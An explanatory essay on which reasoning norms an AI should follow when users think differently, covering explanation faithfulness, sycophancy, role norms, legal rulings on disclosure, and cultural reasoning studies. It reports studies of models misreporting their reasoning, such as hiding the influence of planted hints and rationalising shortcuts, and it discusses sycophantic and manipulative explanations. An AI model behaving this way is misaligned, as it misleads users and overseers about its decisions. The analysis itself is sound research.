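# Whose reasoning style an AI should match when its users think differently

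## What it means for an AI to match a person's reasoning

Artificial intelligence systems give advice on diagnoses, loans, bail and many smaller matters, and they increasingly give reasons for it. The people who receive those reasons think in different ways. A physician may want to know which criteria a patient meets, while the patient may want to know what happened to other people in her position. Each applies a *reasoning norm*, a standard by which a person or group judges whether reasoning is good. Each also has a *reasoning style*, a habitual way of reasoning, such as applying rules, comparing cases or weighing context. Whatever way an AI reasons and explains will suit some of its users better than others.

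Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose *cognitive alignment*, which means designing an AI to reason as its user would with enough time and information, and to report that reasoning faithfully. A designer can achieve either part without the other. For example, a system may accurately describe a procedure that no human would use. It may also follow the same procedure but describe it in terms familiar to its user, which is easier to build and much harder to notice.

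### Reasoning and explanation

An AI might examine a photograph of a mole and recommend a biopsy, the removal of some tissue for a laboratory to test. Its *reasoning*, in a minimal sense, is whatever computation produced that recommendation. Its *explanation* is what it tells a person about why it made the recommendation, which can differ from its reasoning.

In early medical software, a program's reasoning and its explanation of that reasoning did not differ much. MYCIN, a diagnostic program of the 1970s, applied explicit rules, so it could explain a recommendation by listing the rules it had used. A neural network has no such list, so its explanation has to come from another source, such as a second program that probes the network or text that the network itself generates.

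People often want something other than an account of the computation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, sets aside *justification*, which gives reasons to think a decision is good without necessarily describing how anyone reached it. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, propose a class of systems built around the question "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the model arrive at this output?" In their example, the auditor of a loan decision gets a report on which inputs influenced the model, while the applicant gets a narrative about the same decision. Giving them different accounts seems fine as long as the applicant doesn't take the narrative as a description of how the model reached its output.

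A *faithful explanation* reports the considerations that actually produced the output. The computer scientists Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes as the degree to which an explanation convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because they consider a pass/fail standard unrealistic. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a model's answer can be correct and complete even though the stated reasoning did not cause it.

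Mole diagnosis shows how this goes wrong. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy, so ink in a photograph is a clue that a doctor was already worried. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, found that a small open model relied on this clue. When they pasted ink-coloured dots onto images of plain skin, the model assigned a higher probability to "malignant" (for darker skin under both of the prompts they tried, for lighter skin under only one). Suppose such a model explains its diagnosis by citing the mole's uneven edge. The edge may really be uneven, and a dermatologist who checks will agree. But the next patient, with the same mole and no ink, may get a different answer, and nobody could have predicted that from the explanation.

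The obvious way to test from outside whether a model relied on a consideration it cited is to delete that consideration and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six language models this way on 150 questions from a medical licensing benchmark. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model cited the facial features, but deleting them left its answer unchanged, while deleting the heart defect changed it. Across all the questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted.

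The problem is probably smaller than that figure suggests. If three findings each suffice for a diagnosis, deleting any one of them won't change the answer, even if the model used all three. The data fit this explanation, since cited concepts passed less often on easy questions, and less often behind correct answers (21.2%) than behind wrong ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that the models take shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards, and deleting concepts one at a time cannot show which explanation is right.

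### Who the explanation is for

"Match the user" sounds like a clear instruction until one asks who the user is. At least three roles matter:

- the *user*, who operates the system or reads its output;
- the *expert*, who has the training to judge the reasons;
- the *decision subject*, the person about whom someone makes the decision, such as a patient or a defendant.

In a clinic, the dermatologist is both user and expert, and the patient is the decision subject. If the patient photographs the mole at home with a phone, she becomes both user and decision subject, and no expert is there to catch a bad reason. The roles also depend on what the AI does. Keswani and colleagues distinguish AI that aids a decision, AI that acts as a person's delegate, and AI that decides autonomously. In one of their examples, a physician's hospital requires an AI to allocate a kidney on her behalf. An AI that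 reasons exactly as she does would match its user, but the dying patients, who have the most at stake, might find its reasons foreign.

### Four layers of adaptation

*Adaptation* means changing what an AI says, or how it reasons, according to who the user is. That covers some very different things, which sort into four layers:

- **Wording and detail:** the vocabulary, the length, and how much to leave out.
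- **Form of argument:** whether the case for the advice rests on a rule, a similar case, a statistic or a story.
- **Weight:** how much each consideration counts.
- **Conclusion:** the advice itself.

What each layer does is easier to see in a system whose actual reasoning is known. Dermatologists check for five warning signs of melanoma, a skin cancer: asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a diameter above 6 mm, and change over time (*Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*). Suppose the AI checks for these signs and recommends a biopsy whenever it finds two or more. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar classifier, which detects dermatologists' own criteria and infers melanoma from at least two of them. In this mole the AI finds exactly two signs, asymmetry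 and an irregular border. The dermatologist reads that the mole has two signs, that the threshold is two, and that the system therefore recommends a biopsy. This explanation describes the counting faithfully but leaves out how the network decided that the border was irregular.

The first thing an AI can match is the person's wording. The patient reads that her mole is lopsided with a ragged edge, and that two warning signs are enough for the program to suggest taking a small sample. The advice and the considerations behind it are the same, so the explanation is as faithful as before.

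The two versions can have even less in common than that and still both be true. Miller's survey finds that people nearly always want to know why one thing happened *rather than* another, and the unstated alternative varies. The dermatologist may be asking why she should do a biopsy rather than look again in three months, and the answer is the threshold. The patient may be asking why this mole needs a biopsy rather than the one on her arm, and the answer is that the other one is symmetrical and smooth.

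The danger in this layer is what the short version omits. If the patient never learns that two signs is the bare minimum, she may well take a borderline case for a clear one. There is weak evidence, from a study with few raters, that simplicity and completeness conflict in practice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had five physicians and ten laypeople rate chatbot answers to 30 patient questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

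The AI could also change the form of its explanation. Instead of the rule, it could give the patient a statistic about how many such moles turn out to be cancerous, a photograph of a similar mole that was cancerous, or a story about a man who put off his appointment. The advice would still be to have the biopsy, and each of these might be true and may justify the advice well. But each would be a false account of why the program recommended a biopsy, because the program didn't use frequencies, similar cases or the man's story. The AI can easily fix this by saying that the program counted warning signs, then offering the similar mole as an illustration.

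Miller reports that people tend to find a statistic unsatisfying as an explanation unless it comes with a cause, so designers will be somewhat tempted to change the form anyway. Explanations that mirror dermatologists' own criteria do seem to help them. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a study of 76 dermatologists, balanced accuracy (the average of the rates of correctly identified melanomas and correctly identified harmless moles) rose from 79.9% with plain AI advice to 82.7% with explanations added. But the comparison was with no explanation, so it cannot show that the familiar form caused the improvement.

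The story of one man's bad outcome may also frighten the patient into agreeing, even though it doesn't show how often such outcomes occur. If the AI chooses the story because she is anxious, this is *manipulation*, which means influencing someone by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it. It is manipulation even if the advice is correct.

Weight is the easiest layer to get confused about, because it can belong to either the explanation or the reasoning. Suppose the mole is on the patient's cheek and she dreads a scar. The AI might keep its rule but tell her that it gave the scar a lot of thought. The advice would stay the same, and the explanation would be false. Alternatively, the AI might actually take the scar into account by requiring three signs for her instead of two. The advice then changes to taking a photograph and looking again in three months. An explanation that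 mentions the higher threshold is faithful, but the patient's AI and the dermatologist's AI now disagree about the same mole.

Whether an AI may change how it weighs considerations to match a patient depends on what it is weighing. It is at least partly up to the patient how much a scar matters compared with a small chance of a missed cancer, but how strongly a ragged border predicts melanoma is a matter of fact. A single threshold combines the two, so a reader who sees only the final advice cannot tell whether the system has deferred to the patient's values or distorted the evidence.

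Finally, an AI can match a person's conclusion. The patient types that she is sure the mole is nothing. The AI finds the same two signs and applies the same threshold, but tells her that she can wait while telling the dermatologist to go ahead with the biopsy. The patient has offered no new fact about the mole and no considered view about scars, so the two pieces of advice cannot both be good. This is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to say what the user believes or wants to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It tends to make the AI's explanation unfaithful too, because a faithful one ("the program withdrew its recommendation because you disliked it") would reveal the sycophancy.

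Language models can change their answers without disclosing why. Afolabi and colleagues gave three leading chatbots of 2025 exam questions with a hint added at the end that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The chatbots chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, though they had scored 86% or better on the same questions without the hint. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half the cases. A planted hint is different from a patient's opinion, and a model might fairly treat it as information, but failing to mention its influence is harder to excuse.

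### Why language models make the question pressing

A printed checklist has one form, and patients get a separate leaflet only if somebody writes one. Language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can immediately rewrite any answer as a rule for one reader and a story for the next, with almost no extra work. The same few models answer both patients and clinicians. So the choice of how to present the reasoning, which used to fall to the leaflet's author, now comes up in every conversation, usually without anyone noticing.

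This would matter less if the text reliably described the computation. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) notes that users often see only a smaller model's summary of these steps, or a status label such as "analysing", and that even the full text may not reflect the process behind the answer.

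The most informative measurement comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, yes-or-no questions about heart disease, income, moral dilemmas and so on, and collected the answers and explanations. Other language models then had to predict the answer to a neighbouring question, for instance about a patient who differed only in age, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

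gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations carried real information about how they decide but left most of the possible improvement unrealised. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading: every predictor who read them got the neighbouring case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Faithfulness showed no clear trend with size among the proprietary models in the study, so there is little reason to assume that scale alone has fixed this in newer models.

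Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This finding is relevant to a common design in which one program makes a decision and another explains it. *Ensemble Deep Learning and LLM-Assisted Reporting for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) describes a system in which several image classifiers vote on a lesion and a language model then writes a report for clinical records and patient education. The language model receives the name of the disease, a note on whether the classifiers agreed, and a confidence score, but not the image. It is nonetheless instructed to give an overview of the lesion's characteristics "visible in the image". It can describe what such lesions usually look like, in whatever style suits the reader, but it has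 no information about which features of this lesion the classifiers responded to.

Lack and colleagues conclude that people should stop asking models for user-facing reasons altogether. That looks too strong, because Mayne and colleagues found that observers predicted worse without an explanation. But part of Lack and colleagues' argument still holds, because a system can give a completely faithful explanation of a wrong answer, and the reader may follow that answer anyway.

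## Arguments over whose reasoning should set the standard

Suppose a court buys an AI that advises on bail, and its designers can make it reason in any way they like. They could copy the judge who will use it, who mostly compares each defendant with people she has released before. They could make it weigh whatever a good judge ought to weigh, whether or not this judge does. They could build it around reasons that the defendant can follow and dispute. They could use the statistical model that best predicts who will fail to return to court, even if nobody can follow how it works. Or they could run several of these systems side by side and let their advice differ. Each option has serious supporters, and the systems will sometimes give different advice about the same defendant.

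### The user's own reasoning

The judge has to answer for the decision, which is a reason to give her an AI that reasons as she does. Keswani and colleagues defend a qualified version of this view. They grant that accuracy is one of the most important criteria, and that people may not care how a weather forecast is produced. But when the stakes are high and two systems are about equally accurate, they think some people will delegate only to the one that reasons as they would, and a small survey of their own gives this some support. They argue that people tend to interpret other people's thinking by comparing it with their own, so a judge should find it easier to spot a mistake in a familiar line of reasoning, though Keswani and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this directly for AI explanations. They also make a moral argument, that someone who hands over an ethical decision may want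 her delegate to act for the reasons she thinks are right, and not just reach the same verdict.

A system can match a person's past decisions without matching her reasoning. Many systems that learn from human choices assume that people decide by adding up points. Suppose a kidney-allocation system gives each patient one point for every year of life the transplant would add and one for every year on the waiting list. Anna would gain 2 years and has waited 9, so she scores 11. Ben would gain 8 and has waited 2, so he scores 10, and the kidney goes to Anna. A physician who rules out anyone who would gain less than five years would give it to Ben. If she and the system had agreed on every earlier case, her record of choices wouldn't reveal the difference. Keswani and colleagues report that many people described thresholds like the physician's when interviewers asked how they decide. So they want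 designers to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices.

The reasons people give may then conflict with the choices they make. In one of their examples, a hiring manager says he values a variety of educational backgrounds, but his choices show a strong preference for elite universities. Machine learning researchers have traditionally trusted the choices. Keswani and colleagues would rather have the AI follow the reasoning that the manager endorses, so they suggest showing him the conflict and asking whether to change the model or the decision. Similarly, the judge may want the AI to come closer to how she would rule when calm and rested than to how she rules at the end of a long day.

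An AI's reasoning also doesn't have to match the user's exactly. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who have to decide how much personal risk to accept to reach the wounded. The medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who accepted more or less risk than they did, within a professional range. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to a colleague who put his own group first. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI needs soft constraints, which allow some deviation from the user's reasoning, and hard constraints, which allow none.

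The hard constraints also come from the user, which is a problem when the user is prejudiced. If a medic favours his own side and, on calm reflection, still thinks he should, an AI that matched him would favour it too. More time and information can correct haste and ignorance, but they don't reliably correct prejudice. Keswani and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that many users would reject reasoning that relies on gender or ethnicity in ways that reinforce injustice. They also don't claim that matching the user is always best. But the wounded most need protection from the users who wouldn't reject such reasoning. The user's own reasoning therefore seems a good standard when she is investing her own savings, but an incomplete one when her decisions affect other people.

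### The norms of a role

One way to restrain the biased medic is to hold his AI to the standards of his job. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet the standards appropriate to their social roles instead of satisfying their users' preferences. The main reason it gives is that preferences make a poor target. They change over time and across contexts, people often have no settled preference between two very different goods, and some preferences are objectionable. "Do what the user prefers" therefore often doesn't settle what the AI should do, and a role gives more guidance. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting when it is unsure what the person wants and not pretending to know the best option when the choice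 is hard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mostly discuss what an AI should aim at, but their argument extends naturally to how it should reason. On this view, a radiology AI should reason as a good radiologist does, even if its user has picked up shortcuts.

They also point out that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. Developers commonly train chatbots by asking people to compare pairs of answers, usually to say which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. Developers call the result alignment with human preferences, but a rater can judge that an answer meets such a standard without wanting it herself.

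But someone has to write the standard. The role of AI assistant is new, and people disagree about what a good assistant would do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the affected people to negotiate the standards, and they give several replies to the worry that these people won't agree. An AI could follow norms that people *would* agree to if they bargained. If a system barely affects outsiders, disagreement matters little, because each party can run its own system. And people will find it easier to agree on a few rules than on a ranking of every possible outcome. The last reply seems the strongest. Hypothetical agreement is more worrying, because in practice the developer will often be the one who works out what the absent parties would have accepted.

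Established professions have fairly clear norms, but the professionals wrote those norms themselves, perhaps partly for their own convenience.

### The person who bears the decision

A judge who dislikes an AI's reasoning can ignore it, but the defendant has to accept the result. He may also know things the court doesn't. If he can't follow the reasons for keeping him in jail, he can't point out that he missed his last court date because he was in hospital.

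The moral argument for giving him priority comes from contractualism, the view that people should live by principles they could justify to one another. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, these are principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on this view when they write that an AI's standards should be justified to each stakeholder. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. A simple vote would allow it, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto, since they would be the ones harmed.

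The difficulty is that decision subjects care about the outcome. A defendant who wants to go home may reject any reasoning that keeps him in jail, and two patients who need the same kidney will prefer different principles. The contractualist can answer that the test is what a person in the defendant's position could *reasonably* reject, given that other people have claims too. This answer works, but it means someone other than the defendant decides what he could reasonably reject.

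Justifying a decision to someone does not require reasoning as he does. A bail system could apply the court's norms throughout and still show the defendant which facts counted against him, in terms he can check. That explanation may be all he is owed, and it is much easier to provide than an AI that reasons like each defendant.

### Whatever reasoning is most accurate

Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that an AI should model its reasoning on anyone's. Psychologists have described more than 200 cognitive biases, and an AI built to think like a person could share them. Human explanations don't deserve much deference either, because people have little insight into how they reach their conclusions and can easily invent reasons afterwards. Korteling and colleagues ask whether an honest black box might be more trustworthy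 than one that makes up explanations. They argue that trust in AI should rest mainly on objective performance, just as people fly in aeroplanes they don't understand because engineers have tested them, and that designers should build systems that make up for human weaknesses.

Parts of the paper are outdated, such as its prediction that AI would have trouble interpreting human language in the near future. But the argument about trust doesn't depend on that prediction, and gets stronger as the systems improve.

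The argument is weakest on what counts as performance. Laboratory tests can usually establish whether a mole was cancerous, but not who should have received a kidney. Korteling and colleagues say that testers should check a system against the values and goals for which its makers designed it, so somebody has to choose those first. Bail falls between the two cases because records show which released defendants returned to court, but not which jailed defendants would have returned or how much risk justifies jailing someone.

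A model can also score well on a test while following a bad rule. The skin model that relied on dermatologists' ink could do well in clinics that use ink and badly elsewhere. A defender of the accuracy standard can fairly reply that this calls for more varied testing, since tests on unmarked moles would expose the problem and the model's own explanation might not.

It is less clear whether accuracy and familiar reasoning conflict. Keswani and colleagues see no principled reason why they must, and cite early work in which accuracy didn't always fall. But "accuracy" can mean two things. If an AI stands in for a physician, it is accurate when it decides as she would have, and copying how she thinks may well help with that. If it diagnoses cancer, it is accurate when it finds the cancers, and copying her helps only to the extent that she is good at finding them. Restricting a system to rules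 she would recognise also leaves it fewer rules to choose from. This can protect it from absurd rules when there is little data, but with unlimited data the best unrestricted rule will be at least as accurate as the best restricted one, and possibly much more accurate.

### Several standards at once

Perhaps there should be no single standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different standards, each suited to its use, because people have different values and use AI for different things. Korteling and colleagues argue on more practical grounds that a team of humans and machines with different biases will probably make safer decisions than a team with the same biases. Some people also worry that if everyone consults the same few models, one reasoning style will displace the others. In the bail case, the judge could see the verdicts from the official guidelines and the statistical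 model side by side, and look at the file again if they disagreed.

After looking, though, she still has to release the man or hold him. And if users can choose among standards, they can pick whichever one gives the answer they wanted, which is an indirect form of sycophancy. A pluralist can reply that people should be free to choose a standard when the consequences fall mainly on themselves, but should share one when the consequences fall on others. This fits what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say about systems that barely affect outsiders. The distinction is sensible, but it doesn't tell the court which standard to share.

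### Choosing among norms

Psychologists who study reasoning have run into the same problem with much simpler tasks. In a puzzle by Peter Wason, a participant sees four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. She has to say which cards she must turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other."

In classical logic, the cards to turn over are A and 7, because an A with no 2 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with an A behind it. In some logics with a third truth value besides true and false, you can't infer "not an A" from "not a 2", so the answer is A alone. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that the correct choice is the one that gives the most information on average. That choice depends on how common As and 2s are, which isn't given in the puzzle. Whether a participant who turns over only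 the A is right therefore depends on the norm, and whoever scores her needs a further reason to prefer one norm.

Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans think there is no principled reason to choose one standard over another. According to Dewey, in *Arbitrating Norms for Reasoning Tasks*, they want psychologists to stop marking answers right or wrong and just describe how people reason. Dewey objects that success and failure call for different kinds of explanation, so a psychologist who can't tell them apart can't explain either. Whoever is right about psychology, description alone won't help the designers of the bail system, because the system has to recommend something and can't do that without treating some considerations as better reasons than others.

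A more useful reply is that the reasoner's goals determine which norm applies. *The empirical study of norms is just what we are missing* (2014) defends this reply by separating the rules that define an activity from the rules about what to do within it. The rules of chess define the game, but which move to make also depends on what the player wants, and someone who wants to lose quickly should move differently. Similarly, adding two numbers makes sense if they are prices and you want a total, but not if they are barcodes. Classical logic suits a person who is proving a theorem, while a person telling a story needs a logic that allows conclusions to change as new information arrives. In the paper's experiments, people reasoned more classically in a dispute than when simply asked to draw a conclusion.

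On this account, norms vary with goals, but the same norm applies to anyone with the same goal in the same situation. This helps when an AI serves one person. A patient who asks about a mole might want to decide about a biopsy or to understand a decision she has already made, and a good answer depends on which she wants. The account helps less when people's goals conflict. If a judge wants to protect the public and a defendant wants to go home, knowing both goals doesn't determine whose norm the AI should follow.

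Dewey uses the task's instructions to set the standard instead. Participants in Wason's puzzle have to find out whether a rule is true. They aren't told to maximise information, or given the probabilities they would need to do so, which rules out Oaksford and Chater's norm as the definition of a correct answer. The instructions don't specify whether to use classical or three-valued logic. Dewey says this is an unclear instruction, not a hidden fact to discover, and that the experimenter should pick a logic and make the choice clear, perhaps by giving examples of valid inferences.

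Some experimenters deliberately let participants choose the norm. In one study that Dewey discusses, participants could interpret "if" in either of two ways, and the researchers scored them on whether they kept to the interpretation they had used to judge other people. But "hold yourself to the standard you apply to others" is also a norm, and a participant could reject it. Settling that dispute would require a higher norm. Dewey argues that the regress stops only when the task imposes some norm the participants never endorsed. If so, the regress is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI to follow only the norms its user endorses. The hiring manager's commitments conflict, and resolving the conflict requires a norm he may not have endorsed.

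Dewey's proposal is good practical advice for AI systems. The question "Should this man get bail?" doesn't specify a standard for answering it, so a system could say which one it is using. But Dewey also thinks that the initial choice of a task's norm is a matter of luck and therefore can't be criticised. That is fine for a card puzzle, but a defendant has every right to criticise the norm that puts him in jail, and stating that norm clearly doesn't give it any authority over him.

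### Whether different norms mean that anything goes

Philosophers have argued in different ways against the view that no norm of reasoning is better than any other. That view can seem to follow if people reason by different norms and no neutral judge can decide between them, and it would leave an AI with no grounds for correcting anyone's reasoning. Some philosophers concede much more to it than others.

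Stephen Stich concedes the most to users who think differently. In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), he denies that true beliefs are valuable in themselves and judges ways of reasoning by how well they get people the things they value. Because people value different things, the best way to reason can differ between them, and Stich accepts that this is a kind of relativism. But people can still reason badly by this test. If a patient very much wants to live but talks herself out of a biopsy because she is afraid of needles, her reasoning fails by her own standard, and Stich's view wouldn't justify an AI in simply agreeing with her.

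In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), Alasdair MacIntyre argues that standards of rationality belong to traditions and that nobody can reason from outside all of them, but he rejects relativism. A tradition can run into problems that it can't solve by its own standards. If a rival tradition solves them and also explains why the first one couldn't, followers of the first have reasons of their own to accept that the rival is better. This can take generations and may never happen, so it can't guide the design of, say, a bail system this year. But it shows that some standpoints can be better than others even if none is neutral.

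People's norms may also differ less than they seem to. Epstein (2010), in *The Diviner and the Scientist*, discusses a healer among the Azande, a people of central Africa. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard watched him treat a boy for a snakebite. The healer had the boy chew some bark and grass, then cut the boy's foot and sucked at the wound. He also chewed the bark and grass himself, and gave two reasons: nobody could accuse him of having given bad medicine if the boy died, and he had asked the bark to make him belch if the boy was going to recover. The first reason would make sense to any doctor with malpractice insurance, but the second looks like evidence of a different standard of rationality.

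Epstein shows how it might not be. Whether an action is rational always depends on the person's ends. Eating breakfast is rational for someone who wants to be alert and irrational for someone who is about to take a glucose test. This can be written as a single relation with two inputs:

rational(eat breakfast, be alert) is true

rational(eat breakfast, get an accurate glucose test) is false

A *liberal monist* holds that there is one standard of reasoning but adds further inputs to it, such as the knowledge and resources available in the person's community. A healer and an American doctor may then both be taking effective and available means to their ends, even though they have different information about what is effective. But if every feature of a person's situation counts as an input, including laziness, the standard can't rule out anything anyone does as irrational.

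Epstein suspects that a *moderate pluralism* is right. On this view, people have different standards only where the norms form stable clusters with clear jumps between them, perhaps because two cultures have different concepts available. He warns that this is hard to show, and that unfamiliar behaviour alone is poor evidence for it.

His argument suggests that designers should check whether a dermatologist and her patient simply have different aims or information before deciding that they have different reasoning norms. The dermatologist wants to miss as few cancers as possible among thousands of patients, while the patient is thinking about one mole on her face. If that explains why they disagree, the AI can take the patient's aims into account and still treat the evidence the same way for both.

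### What courts and legislators have decided

Courts have had to choose between the professional's standard and the affected person's. The clearest change came in medicine. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English court held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. In *Sidaway* (1985), the House of Lords largely extended this test to the disclosure of risks to patients, so other doctors set the standard for informing patients as well as for treating them.

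Nadine Montgomery's case changed that. She was pregnant and diabetic, with a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this risk because she believed that most women told about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby was born with severe disabilities.

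In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court ruled that Nadine Montgomery's doctor should have told her about the risk of shoulder dystocia in a vaginal birth. A doctor now has to take reasonable care to make the patient aware of any *material* risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. The judges reasoned that doctors need medical expertise to identify the risks of an operation, but not to decide which of them a patient should hear about. They also wrote that if doctors set the standard for disclosure, the law would approve differences in how much respect doctors think their patients deserve.

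So the court kept both standards and applied them to different questions. Medical norms still apply to medical questions, and in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) the same court confirmed that doctors' professional judgement determines which alternative treatments are reasonable to offer. Which of the relevant facts the patient needs in order to choose is judged from her perspective.

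*Montgomery* was about doctors, but several parts of it would apply well to AI. The standard of a "reasonable person in the patient's position" takes account of her situation without letting her set the standard herself, which solves the problem of the decision subject who would reject any unwelcome reasoning. The part about the particular patient requires some adaptation to the individual, so an AI that remembered years of her worries might have to tell her more. The UK Supreme Court also required information that the patient can understand, and said that bombarding her with technical detail doesn't meet the duty. Doctors may withhold information that would seriously harm a patient's health, but not to stop her making a choice they disagree with. An AI that simplified its explanation by dropping whatever might change her mind would violate the same principle.

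The judges accepted that their rule would make the outcome of lawsuits less predictable, but thought that protecting patients justified this. They answered the objection that some patients would rather not know the risks by saying that a patient can tell the doctor so.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had read a report that included his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret, and Loomis argued that he couldn't dispute the score's accuracy without knowing how the program had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because he could check his own answers to the questionnaire and the public records used in the score. But it said that judges may not use such scores to decide whether to imprison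 someone or for how long, and it required future reports to carry written warnings.

Loomis could see the inputs and the output, but not the reasoning that connected them. The judge couldn't see it either, so the program met neither the user's standard nor the decision subject's. It was also hard to defend the program on accuracy, because one of the required warnings was that nobody had yet completed a study validating it on people in Wisconsin.

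The EU's highest court took a different approach in case C-203/22 (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is called a *counterfactual explanation*. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

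This ruling requires something close to a faithful explanation that the person affected by the decision can understand. It doesn't regulate how the system should reason, so a company can still use whatever model predicts best, as long as it can explain the result.

The right has a large gap, however, because the relevant GDPR rules cover decisions based solely on automated processing, and in medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision (Ankolekar, 2026, *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*). Human oversight is meant to protect patients, but it can weaken their claim to an explanation. Ankolekar also questions how independent that oversight is, citing a study in which wrong AI suggestions made radiologists of every experience level more likely to misread mammograms. The gap is somewhat narrower than it looks, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can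 itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers certain high-risk AI systems that organisations use to make decisions about people, even when a human makes the final decision. Anyone significantly affected by such a decision who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Ankolekar notes that the Act doesn't specify what a meaningful explanation would be in a clinic. She proposes checking whether patients can use it, for example by asking them afterwards what the system recommended, how confident it was and what the alternatives were. This would be a demanding test, because by her figures between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information.

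Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, an amendment came into force that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 86 is in a separate section on remedies, in the chapter on market surveillance, so it's unclear whether the delay applies to it. Even if it doesn't, people may struggle to use the right before the high-risk rules apply, because it depends on a system counting as high-risk.

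Even then, Article 86 will cover only the uses on the Act's list, which include emergency triage and decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare. The list doesn't include diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose dermatologist uses such software to assess a mole would probably have no right to an explanation under the article.

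## Studies comparing how people reason across cultures

A hospital chatbot that serves patients in both Seoul and Chicago could explain its advice the same way everywhere or adapt its explanations to each population. Adapting them only makes sense if the populations reason differently. Most of the research on this follows a theory by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues. They hold that Westerners tend towards *analytic reasoning*, which focuses on an object's own properties and applies rules to it, and that East Asians tend towards *holistic reasoning*, which focuses on context and relationships.

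Nearly all the experiments measure how people reason rather than how they think one *should* reason. The latter matters more for deciding whose norms an AI should follow, because someone may have a habit of reasoning that she would happily give up if a friend pointed it out.

### Pairing by category or by relationship

In 1972, the psychologist Chiu gave American and Chinese children picture puzzles that asked which two of three things go together. Shown a man, a woman and a child, American children tended to pair the man and the woman because both are adults. Chinese children tended to pair the woman and the child because the mother takes care of the child. Researchers have since given this kind of task to language models.

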